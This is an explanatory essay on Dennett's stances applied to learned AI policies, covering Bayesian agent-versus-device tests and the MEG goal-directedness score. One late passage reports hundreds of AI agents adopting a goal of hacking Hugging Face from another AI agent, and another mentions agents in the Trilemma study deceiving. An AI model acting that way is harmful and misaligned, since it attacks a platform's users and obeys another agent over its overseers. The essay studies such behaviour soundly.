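# Dennett's physical and intentional stances applied to learning algorithms and AI agents

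## Dennett's three stances and the parts of a reinforcement learning system

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher of mind, distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance reasons from the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. One who takes the design stance assumes that the system works as designed, and one who takes the intentional stance reasons from the beliefs and desires the system would have if it were a rational agent. Dennett applied the stances to people, animals and machines, and his first extended example was a computer that plays chess. He restated the theory decades later in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), published in a handbook of the philosophy of mind.

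Programmers wrote the instructions for Dennett's chess computer. Many of today's AI systems instead come from a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the system behaves well enough, and nobody writes down how the result is supposed to work. People still speak of what such a system "wants" or "is trying to do". Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what this talk commits the speaker to, how to measure whether it fits a given system, and whether a goal that fits a system's past behaviour helps predict what it will do in new situations. Dennett's stances are a common starting point for that debate.

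### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) put his reader in the position of the computer's opponent, who wants to predict its next move. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program's instructions for the current position, and her prediction will be right as long as the machine does not break down. She can do this at several levels of detail, treating the machine as a set of parts that generate strategies and test their consequences, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors and switches. At every level, she assumes that each part performs its function.

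Someone using the physical stance to predict a computer's reply needs to know the actual state of the hardware and trace the energy of the input through the machine until it prints the reply. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but pointless. People mostly take the physical stance toward a computer when something has gone wrong, because it is unplugged or flooded. They cannot predict a breakdown from the other two stances, since both require assuming that the computer is working properly.

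Someone predicting a chess computer's move from the intentional stance asks what the best move would be, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the machine has about the board. She assumes that the machine works as designed and that it is designed well enough to find strong moves. If either assumption is false, the prediction may fail. Dennett called such predictions precarious. He also thought they were the only practical way to predict the best programs of 1971, because those programs had become too complex for even their designers to view from the design stance.

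An alarm clock is an easy case for the design stance. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the observer has to use the physical stance to predict what it will do.

### How to attribute beliefs and desires

The intentional stance needs a procedure to limit what an observer can attribute to an object. In Dennett's version, the observer decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. For example, an observer can predict that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go toward the cheese, without knowing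 anything about the mouse's training.

The working rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. A man who watched someone load a gun will have trouble persuading anyone that he did not know it was loaded. He may not know how many people in the room wore glasses, although he could have counted, because nothing he cared about depended on it. The rule attributes too many beliefs to people, since they forget things, and it never attributes a false one. False beliefs need a separate explanation, which Dennett observed consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone mistakenly believes that there is a snake on the barstool because he has the true belief that he seems to see one.

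To attribute desires to a system, an observer starts with basic ones such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the system believes is the best means to them. Language greatly widens the range of desires an observer can attribute. For example, nobody could work out from a diner's silent behaviour that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy. But Dennett warned that language can also make these attributions less accurate, because speakers often have to express a desire more precisely than they held it before speaking.

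Attributing beliefs to someone requires assumptions about their desires, and vice versa. For example, an observer has to assume that a man wants to stay dry before treating his standing under a tree as evidence that he believes it is raining. Dennett accepted this circularity and named three things that constrain it: what the creature needs to survive and reproduce, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as lapses appear. With enough lapses, the predictions become unmanageable, and the observer drops the rationality assumption and falls back on the design stance.

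### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett held that a true believer is nothing more than a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and voluminously. On this view, a system believes a particular proposition if its most predictive interpretation includes that belief. He therefore did not treat attributing beliefs as a useful pretence that leaves open which systems really have them.

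Treating people, animals and computers as rational agents often yields predictions that the observer could not in practice get by any other method. The criterion seems to let in everything, though, because one can also describe a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. Dennett answered that this description gains nothing, because the observer already knew that the lectern would not move and made up beliefs and desires to fit.

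A thermostat is harder to classify. We can say that it turns off the boiler because it believes the room has reached the desired temperature, though the engineer who built it doesn't need to explain it that way. Dennett counted it as a degenerate case of a believer, with half a dozen beliefs at most. Even those have hardly any specific content, since the same control unit would regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were wired to other inputs and outputs. He then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, an ear, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to learn to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device less suited to any job except heating and makes it harder to interpret its internal states as being about anything else, but Dennett found no point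 in this process at which real belief begins.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter condition for treating something as an intentional system. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. A physiological description probably won't identify anything that unites these episodes and distinguishes them from the rest of the animal's behavior, but the goal of getting food does unite them. One simple mechanism already explains every case of a thermostat's behavior, so attributing a goal to it unifies nothing further. Bennett's condition avoids a problem with how Dennett separates the lectern from the thermostat. If the lectern fails to qualify because the intentional description gains nothing, then the thermostat should also fail for a competent engineer, and perhaps people should fail for a sufficiently clever observer.

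### The Martians and the objectivity of patterns

The philosopher Robert Nozick had pressed that last possibility, and Dennett took it up. Suppose that Martians arrive who find humans as simple as engineers find thermostats. They can predict the activity on Wall Street particle by particle, down to the ink marks that will record the day's closing price, without mentioning beliefs or desires. If only those who need the intentional stance have reason to call people believers, then whether someone has beliefs seems to depend on who is observing them.

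Dennett replied that the Martians would miss some facts about the world. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But they fail to see that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Only an observer who describes the broker as ordering shares can state this fact. In a second example, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and repeats aloud that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and will pick up some wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction by computing every braking manoeuvre along the route, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

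An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether its predictions come true does not depend on her choice. Dennett called this view a mild sort of realism about beliefs.

A decade later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defined a pattern more precisely, using the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form black bars with some specks of noise, the sender can instead transmit "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions", which is shorter as long as the exceptions are few. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

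Dennett's main illustration was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell is off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, and anyone who applies it can predict the future perfectly. Some configurations glide across the grid or consume others. An observer can make predictions by tracking these objects instead of individual cells, but the predictions may fail if stray debris breaks one of the objects. In principle, an engineer could assemble such objects into a general-purpose computer and have it play chess. Someone who recognised the chess program could then predict the grid by thinking about White's best move, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. In Dennett's ranking, physical-stance predictions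 trump design-stance predictions, which trump intentional-stance predictions, but the more accurate stance usually requires an impractical amount of computation.

Dennett's realism had a limit. Two observers may interpret the same person differently and predict her actions differently, yet both may do well over the years, each treating the wrong predictions as noise. Dennett held that there could then be two equally real patterns, with no deeper fact that determines which set of beliefs is the person's own. This matters for anyone who wants to infer a goal from behaviour, because two attributions can disagree about a crucial case while neither has the better record.

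AI researchers took up the intentional stance early. John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, and sometimes necessary to express what people know about its state. In 1982 Allen Newell proposed a "knowledge level" above the level of programs, governed by a principle of rationality. He later wrote a commentary on Dennett, *The intentional stance and the knowledge level*. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings drew on Dennett in their 1995 survey of research on software agents.

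### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to act in an environment, such as a game or a simulated room. At each step the system receives some information about the environment, called an observation, and responds with an action. The environment changes, and the training procedure receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happened. The system's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action.

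The example here is a five-by-five grid with a walker on one square and a goal on another. Both start in new places on each run. The observation is the walker's square and the goal square. There are four actions (up, down, left and right), and a move into the outer wall leaves the walker where it is. The reward is 1 when the walker reaches the goal, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. The policy is a small neural network with 50 inputs (25 for the walker's square and 25 for the goal square), a layer of 32 units, and four outputs that score the actions. It has 1,764 adjustable numbers, usually called weights.

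During training the scores set the probability of each action, so that the walker tries different things. A simple training algorithm waits for the end of a run and computes the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With the discount γ set at 0.9, a run that reaches the goal in five steps has a return of about 0.66, and a run that takes ten steps has a return of about 0.39. For each action a that followed an observation o in that run, the algorithm then changes the weights θ:

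θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a after observation o, ∇ log π(a | o) is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest, and α is a small step size. Every action in a successful run becomes more probable, and actions in short runs gain more than actions in long ones. Over many thousands of runs, direct routes become the most probable. The engineers then freeze the weights, and the walker takes the most probable action at each step.

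The training algorithm and the trained policy are different objects. The algorithm is the update rule and the loop that applies it, while the policy is the network with its final weights. Engineers can delete the update rule and the reward once training ends, and the walker will still reach the goal. Reward was never among the network's 50 inputs and affected the policy only by changing its weights during training. Researchers dispute whether the trained policy has reward as its goal.

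### Predicting the walker's next step

Suppose that the walker stands in the top row, two squares to the left of the goal. To predict its next move from the physical stance, an observer needs the chip's electrical state and temperature, the incoming signals and the relevant physics. The observer follows the currents through the circuits until they settle into the signal that stands for "right". In principle, this method would always give the correct answer, even if the chip were overheating or a stray particle had altered a stored weight. Nobody would use it, however, and observers in practice always lack the measurements or computing power it requires.

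An observer who has the network's 1,764 weights can predict its action by doing the same arithmetic and finding which action scores highest. An ordinary laptop can do this almost instantly. By the standard of the 1971 chess example, this is a design-stance prediction, because it follows the computation and assumes that the hardware carries it out properly. The prediction fails if the hardware malfunctions, but not when the policy plays badly, because the same arithmetic reproduces the bad moves.

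From the intentional stance, the observer needs only the positions of the walker and the goal, not the weights or the chip. She attributes to the walker a desire to reach the goal as soon as possible and true beliefs about where both squares are, so she predicts the action "right". Her predictions fail where training did not make the policy fully rational. For example, some combinations of squares may have come up rarely in training, and the walker might push against the wall forever in those cases.

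The attribution also doesn't always predict a single move. The walker and the goal can occupy 600 different combinations of squares. In 200 of them, the two share a row or column, and one move is best. In the other 400, two moves are equally good, so the observer can rule out only two of the four actions. Dennett noticed the same thing in chess, where an observer using the intentional stance can often narrow the legal moves to about half a dozen, but not to one.

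Listing the policy's choices takes two bits for each of the 600 combinations, or 1,200 bits. If the walker always takes a shortest route, stating its goal determines the choice in 200 combinations and leaves one bit to specify in each of the other 400. The description by goal therefore takes 400 bits plus the statement of the goal. This is shorter than the list, so it passes Dennett's test for a real pattern. If the walker also always goes sideways before it goes up or down, one more short rule replaces the 400 bits, but that rule describes a habit that the desire to arrive soon does not explain.

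### Why the design stance fits learned systems badly

Working through the weights counts as taking the design stance only in a weak sense. Dennett required a design to break a system up into functional parts, and he remarked that some diagrams are not designs because they don't show what the elements they depict do. A list of weights also lacks this information. The engineers know what the multiplication circuits are for, but they assigned no function to the network's seventeenth unit and would have to study it to find out whether it has one.

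The observer can instead predict from the purpose of the whole system. McCarthy suggests this approach in his notes *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (1990), where he describes the design stance as understanding an object through what its design is meant to accomplish. The engineers wanted something that reaches goal squares, so the observer predicts that the walker will go right. This repeats the intentional prediction, using the same information, and there is less reason to trust it than a similar prediction about an alarm clock. A clockmaker chooses the gears so that the bell will ring at the set time. The walker's engineers chose the grid, the reward, the size of the network and the update rule, but left the algorithm to search for a solution. Many settings of the weights would have done equally well in training, and the observer can't tell from the engineers'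 intentions which of them the search would find.

This leaves a gap at the design stance, where a chess programmer would describe one part that generates moves and another that tests their consequences. Dennett's chess programs were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, but a programmer had written each routine for a purpose. A trained network may have comparable parts. In the walker, some units might compare the columns of the two squares and others the rows. A researcher who found such units could use the design stance to predict the walker's behavior, including mistakes that no rational agent would make.

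Dennett's account allows the design stance toward a learned policy even though no human designed it. He counted functions that an observer discovers as well as those a designer intended, and he took the design stance toward hearts and kidneys, whose workings physiologists had to find out by investigation. The stance is harder to apply to most trained networks because the investigation of how they work is far from complete.

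Much of the formal literature on goals and agency leaves out the design stance. It compares the performance of a description that maps a system's inputs directly to its outputs with that of one that derives the outputs from a goal. This groups a table of the walker's 600 responses with an account of units that compare rows and columns, because neither description mentions a goal. The two are very different, since only the account of the units gives an observer a basis for predicting the walker's response to a situation missing from the table.

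## Calling a system an agent when goals predict it better than mechanism

On one view that builds on Dennett, the question to ask about a system is whether goals and beliefs predict it better than any other method the observer could use. That question has an objective answer for each observer, but no observer-independent fact settles whether the system is really an agent. For the walker on the five-by-five grid, an observer who has the network's weights hardly needs to mention goals, while one who sees only the grid has no better way to predict it. The two observers need not disagree about anything, since each can check how well the other's method predicts.

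This view makes attributions of agency testable, because they rest on predictions that come true or fail. It also applies to systems whose internal workings nobody understands, which include most trained networks. And it answers the objection that a machine cannot be an agent because it only runs an algorithm. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) replies to this objection by distinguishing levels of description. A correct account of a program's arithmetic does not make a description of its goals incorrect, just as a correct account of the neurons firing in a voter's brain does not make it false that she voted for the party she preferred.

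List, however, does not accept that agency is relative to an observer. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as its definition. In his analogy, a driving licence indicates that someone can drive, but holding the licence is not the same as being able to drive. An investigator would look for the same evidence on either view. But List's view, unlike the observer-relative one, allows that an observer whose best predictions all use goals could still be wrong about whether the system is an agent.

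### What an observer has to choose first

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument that agency is relative. It defines an agent as a system that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. To apply any of these conditions, an observer has to make a choice that the system doesn't determine. For example, she can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and random number generator, or around only the last few layers. A policy with fixed weights is adaptive if she counts any change of output in response to input as adaptation, but not if she regards the policy as one unchanging function. She also needs a rule for which goals are meaningful, since otherwise she could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill.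 Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system, and therefore not objective. But a quantity can be relative to a frame and still be objective, as velocity is in physics. The analogy is incomplete, because physicists have exact rules for converting velocities between frames, while Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically. They do suggest choosing the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power.

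Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, draw a sceptical conclusion from similar premises. They argue that a measurement of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, so it is not objective. A defender of the predictive view can accept that fit is all there is to measure, but would add that once an observer has chosen the models, the observer does not decide which one fits better.

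### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out how to compute whether a system is better modelled as an agent or as a device. At each time step the system receives an input x and returns an output y, and an observer sees only these sequences. The observer's two hypotheses are that the system is a device, which uses some rule to map its history directly to its next output, and that it is an agent, which chooses its outputs to serve some utility function.

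The observer doesn't know which device she might be looking at, so she considers a whole set of them and gives each device d a prior weight w_d. The weights add up to 1. On the device hypothesis, the probability of the outputs she observed is the weighted average of the probabilities that the individual devices assign to them:

M_d = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

Statisticians call such a weighted combination a mixture. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule shifts the weight toward the devices that predicted them well.

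The agent hypothesis takes more work. For each utility function u, the observer calculates which actions are best at each step, meaning those with the highest expected sum of future utility, with later utility discounted. She assumes that the agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among the rest. She doesn't know the error rate ε, so she averages over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose that there are four possible actions, that exactly one is best at every step, and that the agent takes the best one on K of T steps. The average is then

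π_u = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, K) · 3^(T − K)]

where C(T, K) is the number of ways to choose K steps out of T. Ten best moves in a row receive a probability of 1/11, while someone guessing at random would get all ten right about once in a million tries. One bad move among the ten lowers the probability to 1/330. The observer then averages over the utility functions, each with its own prior weight:

M_g = Σ w_u · π_u

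Orseau and colleagues give the two hypotheses equal prior probabilities of one half. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

This probability is subjective because it depends on which devices and utility functions the observer considers and how she weights them. But observers who make those choices identically and see the same behaviour must get the same probability.

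The comparison explains why people don't usually treat a falling stone as an agent. Anyone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the borderline because the rule "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

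### Trajectories in a grid world

To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle through a small walled maze with red, green, blue and magenta balloons in fixed places. The agent mixture contained four goals, one for each balloon. The devices reacted only to the kind of cell directly in front of the triangle and to the triangle's last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 contexts, and a deterministic device assigns one move to each, which allows about 280 trillion different devices. The device mixture also allows for errors, so it gives a high probability to any trajectory in which the same context keeps leading to the same move.

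The score for each hypothesis is its negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole trajectory. Lower scores are better. Scores are in nats, and a lead of one nat multiplies the odds in favor of the leading hypothesis by about 2.7.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 250 million to 1 for device |
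| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Changing goals midway, with switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | About 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for device |

The odds come from the gap between the two scores. For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the gap is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats, which gives odds of e^6.85, or about 940 to 1. The device description still predicts this route fairly well, because a few reactive rules account for much of the path.

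The device mixture predicts circling well because circling involves few contexts. A system that turns right at every step in open space encounters only four of the 24. After 24 steps it has encountered each of the four six times and always made the same move, so the device formula gives a score of about 17.7 nats. The agent hypothesis scores 37.48 on the 25 steps of circling, which is worse than guessing each move at random (34.7), because none of the four balloons helps to predict a circle.

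The detour to the blue balloon shows that the method doesn't measure only efficiency. The triangle took 30 more steps than it needed, yet the odds that it was an agent were about a hundred times higher than for the direct route to the magenta balloon. The blue balloon was hard to reach, and a system without that goal would probably not have ended up there. The longer path also gave the observer more evidence.

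Orseau and colleagues classified the triangle as a device when it turned each time it met a wall. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes this behaviour without any goal, although they admit that it is tempting to say that such a system "wants to avoid walls".

The result for the random moves is less meaningful than the odds make it seem. Guessing uniformly among four moves for 100 steps scores 138.6 nats, which is better than either hypothesis. The formula divides all the probability between agents and devices, so it must favour one of them even when both predict the moves poorly.

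### Why a change of goal can look like mechanism

In the fourth trajectory, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns toward the green one before reaching the first. If the model allows only one goal per trajectory, the agent hypothesis scores 92.14 nats, far worse than the device hypothesis at 64.49, and the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. Whichever balloon the observer picks as the goal, a long stretch of the path leads away from it. The model must treat those moves as errors, so its estimated error rate is high, which also weakens its predictions for the stretch where the triangle heads straight for that balloon.

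People often change their minds partway through a task, so Orseau and colleagues added a version of the agent mixture in which goals can switch. At step t, the model assigns probability 1/(t + 1) to a switch and t/(t + 1) to keeping the current goal. This adds only a small penalty for an agent that never switches, because the probabilities of keeping the goal at every step multiply to 1/(t + 1), a penalty of about 4.6 nats over 100 steps. With switching allowed, the score for the same path falls from 92.14 to 30.30, and the odds, which had been against an agent, become about 700 trillion to one in favor of one.

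The triangle's behaviour was the same in both calculations, but the observer widened her idea of what an agent might do. The result therefore depends heavily on her models, though the data still constrain her. Allowing switches would not make circling look purposeful, because no sequence of trips toward the balloons predicts a circle well.

### How the prior affects the result

The grid-world experiments use a short list of goals and a simple family of devices. Orseau and colleagues also consider an observer who allows every device that a computer program could describe. The Solomonoff prior, a standard way to weight so many hypotheses, gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs start out more probable.

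This choice limits how strongly the evidence can favour the agent hypothesis. One of the programs is an interpreter that takes a description of a utility function and works out which actions would serve it best. If the interpreter is c bits long and a utility function takes ℓ bits to describe, the two together form a device of about ℓ + c bits that behaves exactly like the agent. Every agent in M_g therefore has an equivalent device in M_d with 2^(−c) times its weight, so M_d is at least 2^(−c) · M_g. The odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches. With a ten-bit interpreter, the limit would be about 1,000 to 1.

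The speed prior weakens this limit because it penalises programs for their running time as well as their length. Working out the best actions can take an enormous amount of computation, so a device that contains the interpreter gets much less weight. But if devices are penalised for the computation that planning takes and the agent hypothesis isn't, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function, from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). They offer this as an example and don't derive the factor of two, so an observer who uses the speed prior has to decide how heavily to penalise goals.

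Their example of a system that strongly invites the intentional stance is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network chooses a move directly from the position and plays at a high level even without the full program's search through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas an intentional description need only say that it wants to win at Go. On this view, a purely reactive system can be an agent if its behaviour is easier to describe by a goal than by its mechanism.

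The example also shows why running time matters. The desire to win takes few words to state, but an observer who predicts a move from it must also work out which moves are good. A short program could find winning moves by searching the whole game. Under the Solomonoff prior, this program is a simple device that competes with the description by goal. The speed prior gives it almost no weight because the search would take impossibly long.

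A system first classified as an agent can be reclassified as a device after longer observation. The walker's goal is much shorter to state than the 1,200-bit table of its responses. But whenever two moves are equally good, the agent model gives both the same probability and so loses one bit. This happens in two thirds of the combinations of squares. If all the combinations are equally common, the losses reach 1,200 bits after about 1,800 moves. If the walker always breaks ties in the same way, the table is the better description from then on, although the walker's behaviour has not changed. An observer could make the agent model the better description again by adding the tie-breaking habit to it, as Orseau and colleagues did with switching.

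### An earlier Bayesian version

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, had already described his method as reversing the intentional stance with Bayes' theorem. He wanted a precise version of the moral theory that tells people to satisfy preferences, and for that he needed a way to find the preferences of a physical object. His worlds are cellular automata such as the Game of Life. The object is a pattern of cells at a particular time, with no separate channels for input and output. The probability that the pattern s has the utility function u is

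P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s)

P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked the pattern s. If many other patterns would serve u equally well, each has only a small probability. This is why an object doesn't count as wanting to increase entropy just because it does so, since nearly everything does. The prior P(u) favours utility functions with short descriptions, which guards against goals tailored to fit the object.

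Instead of using a rival device hypothesis, Oesterheld expects meaningless patterns to get a high probability only for constant utility functions, which rate every outcome the same and so express no preference. He takes the observer-relative position that there is no true utility function behind the calculation, because only the physical pattern exists. His method is impossible to compute even for a simulated grid, since it sums over all possible utility functions and relies on a prior that no program can calculate. *Agents and Devices* gets numerical results by limiting the problem to a few goals and a system with known inputs and outputs.

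### Beyond the toy world

That narrowing limits what the experiments can support. Orseau and colleagues chose the four goals by hand, but a real investigator would have to search a vast space of possible goals. Unless that space is restricted, the comparison could become uninformative, because every deterministic behaviour is optimal for some goal. The agents also know the maze's layout. The general theory allows agents to be uncertain and to learn, but the experiments don't test whether a false belief explains a wrong turn, though people taking Dennett's intentional stance often explain errors this way. Every error in the experiments is random, whereas a weak chess player repeats the same kinds of mistake.

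The device hypothesis is narrow as well. Orseau and colleagues present it as a counterpart of the physical stance and say that they ignore the design stance. But their devices are rules that map inputs to outputs, without reference to forces or voltages, and a rule like "turn right at a wall" resembles a design-stance description more than a physical one. In the experiments, devices react only to the next cell and the last move, while the agent model uses the triangle's exact position in the maze. Part of the agent model's predictive advantage may come from this extra information rather than from the goal.

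Xu and Rivera (2024) later extended the idea to larger systems in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They pointed out that earlier tests covered only small grid worlds and proposed a ratio that is easier to estimate. The ratio compares the probability of getting a policy by drawing a random reward function and solving for a near-optimal policy with the probability of drawing that policy at random. They trained classifiers to estimate such ratios in randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions, then tried an analogue on Meta's language model Llama 2. There, a classifier used the model's internal activity to distinguish between versions trained on a signal from one word fragment per text and versions trained on a signal from every fragment, and it also worked on a second set of mathematics problems. The classifier therefore distinguishes two training methods,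 but it is a further assumption that the sparser signal produces more goal-directed models.

Current AI systems support the predictive view better than the thermostat did. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, agrees that a calculator's goal belongs only to its human operator, but finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from another AI agent rather than from a person. An investigator who looked only at the human instructions would have missed the goal that best predicted what the agents did.

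Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the other half of the intentional stance, the attribution of beliefs. They asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from its answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the remaining answers. They required that a stronger belief steadily raise or lower the chance of a given choice, because otherwise one number could encode almost any behaviour.

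For the most capable models, these predictions reached accuracies above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate, so the method does not find a coherent belief in every system. Inferring a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. Belief is therefore a good predictor in these settings, but the result doesn't establish that it predicts better than the best device would. *Agents and Devices* uses that comparison to decide whether to call a system an agent.

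*Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, appeals to a similar test for goals. The test is whether an observer who infers an agent's goal from the first half of its run can forecast the second half far better than one who attributes no goal. The study reports that this was usually true in its experiments and uses it to justify words such as "deceive", but makes no claim about the agents' mental states. However, forecasting without a goal is a weaker baseline than the one Orseau and colleagues used. A stricter test would compare the goal with the best rule that leaves goals out, such as one that predicts each step from the last few.

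## Measuring how far a policy is directed at a goal

Orseau and colleagues calculated the odds that a system is an agent. Those odds usually grow the longer the observer watches, and they don't measure how closely the system's behaviour follows its goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes Dennett's criterion a matter of degree. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better an observer predicts a policy by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

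The running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to the left or right with equal probability, and the mouse observes which before it moves. The observer describes the situation with a causal model, which lists the variables and how they affect one another. The cheese's position affects the mouse's movement, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer then treats the movement as a decision and tries out a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

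### The most random policy at each level of success

A utility function by itself predicts only what a perfect agent would do. If the observer predicts that the mouse will always go to the cheese, she gives every wrong turn a probability of zero, so a single wrong turn refutes her prediction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for agents at every level of competence by building a model policy for each expected utility that some policy could attain. The observer then uses whichever model predicts the mouse best.

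Many policies can attain the same expected utility. One mouse might go the right way three quarters of the time, wherever the cheese is. Another might always find cheese on the left and guess when it is on the right. Both get the cheese three quarters of the time, but wanting cheese doesn't imply being better at finding it on the left. For each level of utility, MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random policy, the one with the highest entropy. This follows the physicist Edwin Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, under which a modeller assumes nothing beyond the stated constraint. In this case the model policy is equally accurate on the left and the right.

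The score is

MEG_U(π) = max over q in Q_U of E_π [ Σ_t ( log q(a_t | o_t) − log(1/n_t) ) ]

Here π is the policy under study and U is the utility function. Q_U is the set of model policies, containing the most random policy for each attainable expected utility, and q is one member of that set. At step t, π takes action a_t after observing o_t, and q(a_t | o_t) is the probability that q assigns to that action. Random guessing among the n_t available actions would assign that action a probability of 1/n_t. The sum Σ_t runs over all the decisions, and E_π is the average over the situations and actions that occur under π. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

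### The mouse example worked through

Suppose that the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. For a single decision, the most random policies have the form

q_β(a | o) = exp(β · U(a, o)) / Σ exp(β · U(a′, o))

where U(a, o) is the expected utility of action a given the observation o, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the better action more and more reliably.

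Let p be the probability that the model gives to going toward the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.8. To find the matching β, divide the probability of going toward the cheese by the probability of going away from it:

0.8 / 0.2 = e^β / e^(−β) = e^(2β)

So e^(2β) = 4, and β = ½ log 4 = log 2. The model's average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing gets log ½ = −0.69. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats.

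For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, β grows without limit and the model's log probability approaches 0. The score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

Predictable behaviour does not guarantee a high score. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, the same as a mouse that moves at random, so the cheese-seeking model that fits it best is random movement, and it scores 0. A mouse that always finds cheese on the left but guesses when the cheese is on the right scores 0.13. An observer who knew this mouse's habit could predict its moves 0.35 nats better than random guessing, but the desire for cheese accounts for only part of that improvement.

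MEG uses a weaker baseline than *Agents and Devices*. A mouse that turns toward the smell of cheese by simple reflex also scores 0.69, because MEG compares predictions based on the goal only with random guessing, not with predictions from the rule "turn toward the smell".

### Rescaling, bounds and causal influence

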